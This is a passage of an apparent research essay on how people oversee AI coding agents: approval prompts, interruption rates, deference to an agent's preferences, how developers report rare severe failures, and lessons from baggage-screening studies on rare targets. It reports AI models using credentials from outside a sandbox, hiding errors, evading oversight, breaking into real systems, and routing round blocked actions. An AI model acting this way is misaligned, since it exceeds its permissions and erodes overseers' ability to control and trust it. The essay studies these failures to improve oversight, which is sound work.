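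Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 out of every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in each mode, and the safety system flags all of them. If it flags 1,000 out of every 10,000 manual sessions but 2,625 out of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally risky. Without the flagging rates, we can't tell whether anything like this happened.

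Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who follow the advice will do more of their riskiest work under manual approval. Serious accidents would then be more common in manual sessions even if people and auto mode were equally good at preventing them. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random for similar tasks.

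If people see only the actions that a check has blocked, they see a higher proportion of dangerous actions than in the agent's full record. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the latter being the rate in Anthropic's March tests on ordinary traffic. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, and the other 11 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone being asked. About 18% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions, so each would be far more worth reading. In practice, the agent usually looks for a safer route after a block, and the user hears about only some of the blocks.

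### From approving to interrupting

Users can supervise a coding agent by interrupting it as well as by approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode existed, covers both in Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

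Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only 4 percentage points.

Some of the rise may come from the change of mode itself, since a user who sees every action in advance can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. But if each mode had a fixed interruption rate, whatever the user's experience, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when letting the agent run to produce the observed rise. That gap seems too wide for the change of mode to explain all of the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts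 about when to step in, or may set harder tasks that need more human input.

The comparison is also between different people. It covers users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred from the start to let it run, and those unhappy with it are unlikely to have reached 750 sessions.

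Interruptions are better evidence of monitoring than approvals, because a person usually has to notice something to stop it. But they show only that the user was watching at that moment, not during the turns that ran uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting keeps a long task on course, but a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reacts. In the OpenClaw incident, an overseer who noticed within minutes still lost mail.

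Heavy users can hardly read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the process as a whole. This supports the idea that supervision changes form, but it doesn't show that the new form catches severe failures.

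Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who hand over the work get less practice at it, lose track of what the agent is doing, and become worse at recognising mistakes. Their approvals then become misleading, and if developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

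On this view, users may refuse less and less because they are giving in, even if the agent hasn't improved. The fall in refusals between March and August is consistent with this, but the rise in interruptions with experience is evidence against it. Neither is conclusive, because the agent and its tasks were also changing. Inside Anthropic, for example, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Attentive overseers should also intervene less as an agent improves.

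Mitchell and colleagues expect the loss of skill to last, and reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use critically. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but much of their evidence about declining skills comes from outside agent supervision, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. To show that supervising agents erodes skills, researchers would need to test the same overseers, without an agent's help, before and after months of supervision.

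Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer and better-chosen requests, with related changes grouped for review and machines checking whatever needs no human judgement. The two sides disagree about whether someone who has mostly let the agent run will still be able to step in. Planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, which Mitchell and colleagues propose, could test this. The study of 1,053 testers planted such errors in permission prompts, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of interruptions. In that study, an agent running freely would begin a harmless imitation of a dangerous operation, and researchers would record whether experienced users stopped it in time.

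### Deferring without a track record

The high approval rate early in the testers' sessions suggests that people may go along with an agent before it has earned any trust. A randomised trial from October 2026, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, supports this. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (using statistics to work out what causes what) to analyse data with Claude Code, estimate what an advisory programme did for farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

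The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a choice between measuring crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know it had been assigned a preference.

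Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if they had ignored the agent. We would see 86% if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and the other 28% split evenly. Herdagdelen and colleagues also estimate the effect at 72 percentage points.

Participants could not have based this on the agent's record on such decisions, because neither option was wrong and the agent could not succeed or fail by favouring one. They could still have carried over a good impression from its coding, as people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their view of an AI from one task to the next. Participants had some grounds for a good impression, because IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. But neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far participants followed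 the agent, although a modest difference would be easy to miss with 50 people.

Who spoke first probably mattered. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants may have had no view to begin with. But the agent also changed the minds of participants who had already taken a side, who switched 60% of the time when it disagreed.

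Participants' own accounts would have revealed little of their reliance on the agent. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation that asks its overseers how much they rely on an AI could therefore get sincere answers that are far too low.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and coding agents don't normally do this so deliberately. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task had relatively low stakes and touched on few values, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about. Accepting either of two defensible options is also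 a much less serious lapse than approving a dangerous command.

By the time a permission prompt appears, the agent has already chosen a command and the user only has to agree. If users approve some commands because the agent chose first, giving them a more accurate idea of how often it fails won't change those approvals. Asking users to write down what they expect the next command to do before they see it might help more, though few programmers would put up with doing this many times a day.

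## How developers report rare severe failures

A programmer who has approved a few thousand commands is unlikely to have seen a failure that happens once in 100,000, but the agent's developer, with millions of sessions to search, may have seen it many times. Developers' reports could therefore make up for an overseer's limited experience, if they cover how often severe failures happen, how much harm they do and what triggers them. In 2026, the relevant reports from AI companies gave success rates, rates of a particular bad behaviour, or accounts of individual incidents.

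### Success rates and misbehaviour rates

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes this as a relative increase of 10.2%. By the same figures, the number of missed vulnerabilities fell by 44%, from about 342 to 190. Neither percentage distinguishes trivial flaws from ones that let an attacker take over a server. The success rate also doesn't account for damage a model might cause while finding a vulnerability.

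Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists individual achievements, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are good evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often it succeeds at similar tasks.

Anthropic measured misbehaviour separately by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counting the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. This rate is more useful to an overseer than a success rate because it measures behaviour they would want to stop. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but reliably detecting a difference as small as that between 3.1% and 3.3% would take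 more than 100,000 scenarios per model.

The 3.1% comes from a test in a sandbox that Anthropic had weakened, which gave the models opportunities that most tasks don't, so it is not the chance that the model will misbehave on an ordinary task. If one ordinary task in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity, and the model takes it as often as it did in the test, about one task in 32,000 would involve outside credentials or files. For someone who runs the agent next to live passwords all day, the rate could be much closer to 3.1%. The figure also doesn't account for severity, so reading a harmless file counts as much as using a stolen password to change a live database. Test rates may also mislead if a model acts differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked such suspicion to a choice Mythos 5.2 made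 in 43% of audit transcripts.

Rates from real use avoid the problem of artificial opportunities, but readers still need to know the denominator. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain kinds of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce a hundred in one task, so an overseer who approves whole tasks needs the rate per task. If misbehaviour occurred independently in 0.01% of completions, about 1% of tasks with a hundred completions would contain some. If it occurred in clusters, fewer tasks would be affected, but each of those would contain more of it.

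### Nineteen incidents and no denominator

OpenAI has published accounts of individual cases, including six on 16 September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these six as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. They came from training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). In these cases, models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October, which brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June, according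 to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

These accounts show that such failures happen, roughly how they unfold and how much harm they did. They don't show how often the failures happen, because the same list of nineteen cases could come from 19,000 agent runs, a rate of 0.1% (the same as System B's rate of severe failure), or from 190 million runs, a rate of one in ten million.

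A reader also can't tell whether things are getting better. OpenAI labelled two of the October cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. Such delays make the latest months look quieter than they were, because people haven't yet found or published everything that went wrong in them. A cluster of incidents in May and June could mean that the agents of that period were worse, that OpenAI gave them more dangerous tasks or that its staff searched those months more thoroughly. Incident counts are even less reliable for comparing companies, because a company that never looks for incidents will have none to report.

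Reporting a denominator helps only if it is the right one. Anthropic has published several denominators for cases in which its models exceeded their instructions and affected real organisations during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately switched on internet access.

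| Where the incidents were found | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many unrelated tests and training runs | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows describe almost the same incidents, yet the rates differ by a factor of about 2,600. Anthropic had a good reason to widen its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts, which was to make sure it hadn't missed anything. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with one. An overseer about to connect an agent to the internet should care much more about the top row, even though with only 43 runs, the true rate in that test could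 be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. AISI also ran the model without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's general-release models, so that rate doesn't apply directly to ordinary use.

A count of incidents also depends on how well the search works. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access, including the fourth incident. In the wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents, assuming the four were no easier to find than the rest.

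Incident accounts are most useful for their detail. The four break-ins all began with the same kind of misconfiguration. An overseer who knows this can check the network settings before starting a test, which they would not know to do from the rate of one in 47,000 alone. Someone planning to move an agent from a toy inbox to a real one would also have gained more from a description of how agents lose instructions than from a precise estimate of how often they do.

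### The Princeton reliability profile

Researchers have proposed fuller reports than any of these. In their paper on agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They score an agent between 0 and 1 on four dimensions:

- Consistency is how similarly the agent behaves when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the score on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36.
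- Robustness is how well the agent's accuracy holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. If accuracy drops from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong.
- Safety combines how often the agent violates a constraint with how severe its violations are.

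The overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because good scores on the other measures could hide a rare catastrophe. In tests of 15 models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly. Recent models violated constraints much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

The safety score is

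Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation, and the harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that do occur. With System A's failures counted as low-severity violations (0.25) and System B's as high-severity ones (1), the scores are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Harm score | 0.75 | 0 |
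| Safety | 0.9875 | 0.999 |
| Expected loss per task | 1 unit | 10 units |

B gets the better safety score despite its higher expected loss, because the severity scale understates how much more harm its failures cause. The harm score alone does show the problem, so readers can see it if a developer publishes both components rather than only the combined score.

B would also have the higher overall score. If both systems fail at random, outcome consistency over many runs would be about 0.81 for A and 0.996 for B. If each also states a confidence equal to its true success rate on every task, A would score about 0.95 for predictability and B about 0.999. B would get that score even though its stated confidence would be the same before a disaster as before a success.

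Rabanser and colleagues propose treating any deterioration in the safety metrics as a violation of a hard constraint, which good scores elsewhere can't offset. This would stop a developer from trading a little more danger for a lot more consistency, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B. Replacing A with B would break the constraint by lowering the harm score from 0.75 to 0, and replacing B with A would break it by lowering compliance from 0.999 to 0.95. A minimum safety score of 0.99 would be worse, since it would admit B and reject A.

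A limit on expected loss, measured in the organisation's own units, would rank the two systems correctly. If the limit were 2 units per task, A would pass and B would fail. But to show with 95% confidence that a system with failures as severe as B's stays under that limit, a developer would need about 15,000 tasks with no failures. One of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study, a simulation of airline customer service, has 26 usable tasks, and the researchers ran each five times. System B would have an 88% chance of completing 130 such runs without a failure. Its compliance and safety scores would then both be a perfect 1, and there would be no violations from which to calculate a harm score.

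The study also used a language model to judge which actions were violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may be unreliable. When failures are rare, even small errors by the judge can greatly distort the measured rate. If it wrongly flagged a severe violation in one of every 200 clean tasks, B's measured rate of severe failure would be six times its true rate.

Rabanser and colleagues want stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves, reasoning that the person can catch mistakes. But in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that developers should be careful about relaxing the requirements just because a person approves the work.

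### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Even a complete report can fail if people don't act on it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted images of tissue samples by whether the patient had a made-up disease. An AI advised them on 60 images, and they then sorted another 25 without it. For each participant, the AI's errors were all of one kind, either finding disease in healthy patients or missing it in sick ones.

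Before starting the first experiment, 64 people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was correct 80% of the time, and 59 got neither figure. Stressing the error rate reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong advice more than stressing accuracy did. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. The researchers recorded which advice people followed, so these results concern reliance.

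The wording of a performance figure doesn't always affect trust. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less, and accepted fewer of its recommendations, when they were given any performance figure than when they were given none. It made no difference whether the figure was a 20% error rate or 80% accuracy. Kim and Song used a survival exercise rather than a medical task, and Vicente and Matute suspect that higher stakes make people more sensitive to wording.

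A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased, without a figure, also reduced how much bias people picked up. But in the third experiment, people with an AI still made more errors than people without one, even when they had read the warning. The type of error, a missed disease or a false alarm, had no significant effect in either of the last two experiments. Participants had little reason to treat the two differently, because the disease was fictional and nobody suffered from a wrong answer. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that people don't adjust their reliance to how serious a mistake would be in real medicine, where missing a disease is often much worse than a false alarm.

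The same wording probably wouldn't work for rare failures. "20% wrong" sounds bad, but "0.1% wrong" sounds excellent and may lead an overseer to relax. For System B, the wording would have to include how much damage a failure does, for example "one task in 1,000 destroys 10,000 units".

### Frequencies and simulated outcomes

That example also replaces a percentage with a count, which helps people solve some kinds of problem. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when the problems used natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group.

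An overseer faces the same kind of problem when a monitor flags one of an agent's tasks. Suppose System B's monitor flags 90% of severe failures and 1% of other tasks. Natural frequencies reduce the calculation to one division. Of every 10,000 tasks, 10 are severe failures, and the monitor flags 9 of them and about 100 of the other 9,990. Only 9 of the 109 flagged tasks, or about one in 12, are severe failures, though many people would conclude from the percentages that a flagged task probably is one.

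Natural frequencies make it easier to combine several rates, but they may not make people take a single low rate more seriously. An overseer can understand that a failure happens once in 1,000 tasks and still expect the next task to go well.

Another approach is to let people experience the odds through a simulator. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave participants well-known probability problems and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. Even people with little statistical training reached accurate answers this way. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) had people divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Compared with people who had only read a description, those who had sampled the risky fund's possible returns put more money into it and thought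 a loss was less likely.

More willingness to take risks may be good for savers who are too timid, but it would be dangerous for someone supervising System B, because an overseer who runs 100 simulated tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. A simulator that shows one task at a time therefore reproduces the description-experience gap it is supposed to solve, with the developer now supplying the misleading experience.

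It would help if each press of the button simulated a year of 10,000 tasks and showed the total loss. A would lose about 10,000 units in a typical year and B about 100,000. B would do at least as well as A in no more than about one year in 2,000, so even an overseer who looked at only three or four years would almost certainly see which system loses more. The sample would still be small, but almost every year in it would include B's rare failure. However, the simulator needs an estimate of how often B fails. If the developer has only 300 clean tasks to base it on, the simulated years will reflect the developer's assumptions more than B's record.

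### Warnings before and after safe experience

The timing of a warning may matter as much as its wording. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) compared people who learned of a rare danger before making risky choices with people who learned of it after a run of safe outcomes. The late warning had less effect, even though both groups ended up with the same information.

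When failures are rare, safe experience is seldom strong evidence against the warning, so it gives overseers little reason for that resistance. Suppose an overseer has seen System B complete 300 tasks without a severe failure, and then reads that it fails severely once in 1,000. If the warning were true, a clean run of that length would still happen 74% of the time, so the overseer should take the warning almost as seriously as they would have on the first day.

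Published incident accounts usually come late, because many users will have had months of safe experience with an agent by the time its developer has found, investigated and disclosed a failure. A developer could instead show the known severe failures when someone first installs the agent, and again before the user switches off the permission prompts. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people read about the AI's errors before they had worked with it, so warning established users may bring a smaller benefit than the experiments found.

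An early warning may still lose its effect over time. In the button experiments, people who knew the odds of a large loss grew more willing to risk it after a few rounds of feedback. The permission-prompt testers also caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Repeating the warning might slow that decline, though people tend to stop reading a message that appears every day.

### Rewriting the record of A and B

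Suppose A and B have each completed 300 tasks. A has failed 15 times, as expected, and B has not failed at all. A developer could report these records in several ways:

| Report | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95% success | 100% success |
| Counts by severity | 15 small failures, no severe ones | no failures of either kind |
| Counts with an upper bound | 15 small failures; severe failures in at most 1% of tasks | no small failures; severe failures in at most 1% of tasks |
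| Upper bound on expected loss, given the most one failure can cost | 1.5 units per task | 100 units per task |

The average and the counts by severity both make B look better, because B's severe failure hasn't happened yet. An upper bound shows how little can be learned from 300 tasks, but the bound on severe failures is the same for both systems. Only the last row shows the difference between them. For A, it multiplies the highest failure rate compatible with 15 failures in 300 tasks, about 7.6%, by a cost of 20, which gives about 1.5. For B, it multiplies 1% by 10,000, which gives 100.

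To fill in that row, someone has to know that A can lose at most 20 units on a task, perhaps because it only drafts text that a person edits, and that B can lose 10,000, perhaps because it has permission to delete a database. Developers and users can often work this out from an agent's permissions before it has done any tasks. A report that leaves out these possible losses is incomplete, however many tasks it covers.

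Counts by severity become much more informative after 10,000 tasks. By then, A would have about 500 small failures that cause 10,000 units of harm in total, while B would have about 10 severe ones that cause 100,000. B would still have the higher average success rate, at 99.9% compared with 95% for A.

The only evidence cited here from people working with an AI supports the wording of error rates and general warnings, and the AI in those experiments was wrong a fifth of the time. The evidence for natural frequencies comes from textbook problems, and the evidence for simulated outcomes comes from probability puzzles and investments. Counts by severity and upper bounds have not had a comparable test with overseers. A developer could run one by giving programmers the same agent with different versions of its record, asking them how often they expect a severe failure, and then planting a dangerous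 command among the permission prompts. Comparing their estimates and the share of planted commands they block would show whether the format changes their beliefs and their behavior.

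## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Many airports already test their baggage screeners by planting fake threats. A screener decides within seconds whether an X-ray image shows a weapon or a harmless bag. Nearly every bag is harmless, but one missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands has a similar job, but researchers have studied it far less.

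### Misses rise as targets become rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays somewhat like those screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses is called the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found much the same effect when people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The first three columns below show their results for ten people who could not change their answers.

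| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 2.46 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 2.85 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.24 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from other things from how readily they report one. Suppose every display leaves an impression of some strength. Impressions from harmless displays vary around zero, and those from displays with a target vary around a higher average, both with a standard deviation of one. The distance between the two averages is the person's sensitivity, *d*′. The person reports a target whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, which researchers call the criterion. Then

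*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and the threshold is −*z*(false-alarm rate). In the top row, the hit rate is 90%, so *d*′ is 1.28 + 2.46, or 3.74. In the other two rows it is 3.73. By this calculation, people could tell tools from other objects equally well at every prevalence, but wanted a stronger impression before reporting a tool when tools were rare. The calculation is rough, because it uses group averages and the lowest false-alarm rate rests on only about six false alarms.

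Raising the threshold is sensible for someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. An impression that is 49 times as likely from a display with a tool as from one without means a 98% chance of a tool when half the displays have one, but only a 50% chance when 2% do. The costs of the two mistakes matter too. If *p* is the prevalence, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is

*d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]/*d*′

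Suppose that missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. At 2% prevalence and a *d*′ of 3.73, the best threshold is about 1.06. A screener who used it would miss about 0.4% of weapons and stop about 15% of harmless bags. The best threshold still rises as weapons become rarer, but it stays far below the one at which people missed 31% of the tools.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were no less prone to this shift than novices. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results. Most experiments put rare targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and few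 went below 1%, although real threats are much rarer than that.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about baggage screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players were looking for 78 kinds of item, so they often had something to find, but they still missed most of the rarest ones. An overseer who regularly catches an agent's small mistakes could likewise be bad at catching a kind of mistake that hardly ever happens.

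### Hasty answers and failed cures

Some misses happen because people answer before they have finished thinking. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. As tools became rarer, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of them before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. The corrections clearly helped, but with only ten people, a modest remaining effect of prevalence could easily have gone undetected.

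People in that experiment answered in under three seconds on average. Screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so hasty answers probably explain a smaller share of errors in medicine. A programmer clicking through permission prompts may work at a pace closer to the screener's. A short delay before an approved command runs, with a button to cancel it, might therefore prevent some accidents, but only if the programmer had recognised the danger.

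*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies, most of which have failed. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Studies of having two people search the same images have had mixed results. Asking people which object looked most like the target did remove the effect, but this method flags something in every bag. When researchers then asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

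In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms. Newly trained airport screeners also went through a burst when they searched five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many banned objects. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they found a larger share of the objects in that set and still detected more in the fifth than before the burst, although some of the later improvement could have come from practice.

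Feedback helps in a burst, even though Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer makes the prevalence effect worse. This is probably because feedback teaches people how common targets are. When targets are rare, people repeatedly learn that there was nothing to find, whereas during a burst they learn that targets are common. Most overseers get little feedback, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how far their thresholds rise.

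### Scattering targets through the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work as well scattered through the task as bunched together. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also got 50 displays with a planted T, spread at random among the others, which raised the share of displays containing a T to 25%. After each planted display, a red circle showed where the T was. These students found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without planted ones, and scattering the planted Ts worked about as well as bunching them together.

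The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, people searched for Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. An eye-tracking experiment suggests why. People looked first at objects resembling the kind of target that the researchers planted most often, so they were less likely to miss a target of that kind by failing to look at it.

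By the same logic, planting file-deleting commands among an agent's requests might not help a programmer notice a command that leaks a password. But Ts and Os share almost no features, and real dangers may share more. Wolfe and colleagues planted guns and knives that differed from the ones people later had to find, and detection still improved.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that the system shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Many countries require it. At many airports under EU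 rules, screeners who catch too few planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The evidence that planting threats improves detection is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may also differ in other ways, such as better training. Outsiders can't easily check, because American performance data are secret. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some airports had not sent their results to the national database as required. It also found that officials did not systematically analyse screeners' test results for national trends.

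Evidence from medicine is less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases to test the reader (catch trials) did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

### What a high hit rate can hide

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of planted images. That rate is good evidence of how well they catch real threats only if the images are realistic, and some are not. Some show a gun that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or one lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they saw a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario in 34% of them. The figure was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in a bag.

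If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% means they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. They might catch an even smaller share of real threats, since the people who hide them try to make them hard to see. Screeners might also start looking for signs of bad editing instead of weapons, which would raise their scores without helping them find real threats.

Screeners could also learn to recognise the planted images. Over a year, the airport's system used each threat image in the study about 376 times on average, across all its screeners. A screener who has seen the same pistol many times may recognise it at once and still miss an unfamiliar one. Replacing the images often and choosing them to cover many kinds of threat would help.

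The hit rate also ignores false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would catch every planted image, but would also flag every harmless bag. Flagging just a few more bags can raise the hit rate even if the screener is no better at spotting threats, so airports would also need to track how often screeners flag harmless bags. Chance also affects scores based on few images. If a screener who catches 88% in the long run sees 20 planted images a month, they will catch fewer than 80% in about one month in twelve.

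### Experiencing failures and being told about them

A developer could plant failures in training instead of during the work, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did in 2008 when they let trainees experience failures of an automated decision aid. The spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues suggests that one early failure can make people check more, but that checking more won't prevent every error.

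Telling people to be sceptical would be cheaper than planting threats. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such an instruction at Paderborn University with 131 people who sorted images, first alone and then with advice from a supposed AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%. Everyone was told that the AI could make errors, but one group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

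| | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 44% | 46% |
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 86% |
| Gain in *d*′ from having advice | 0.85 | 0.89 |

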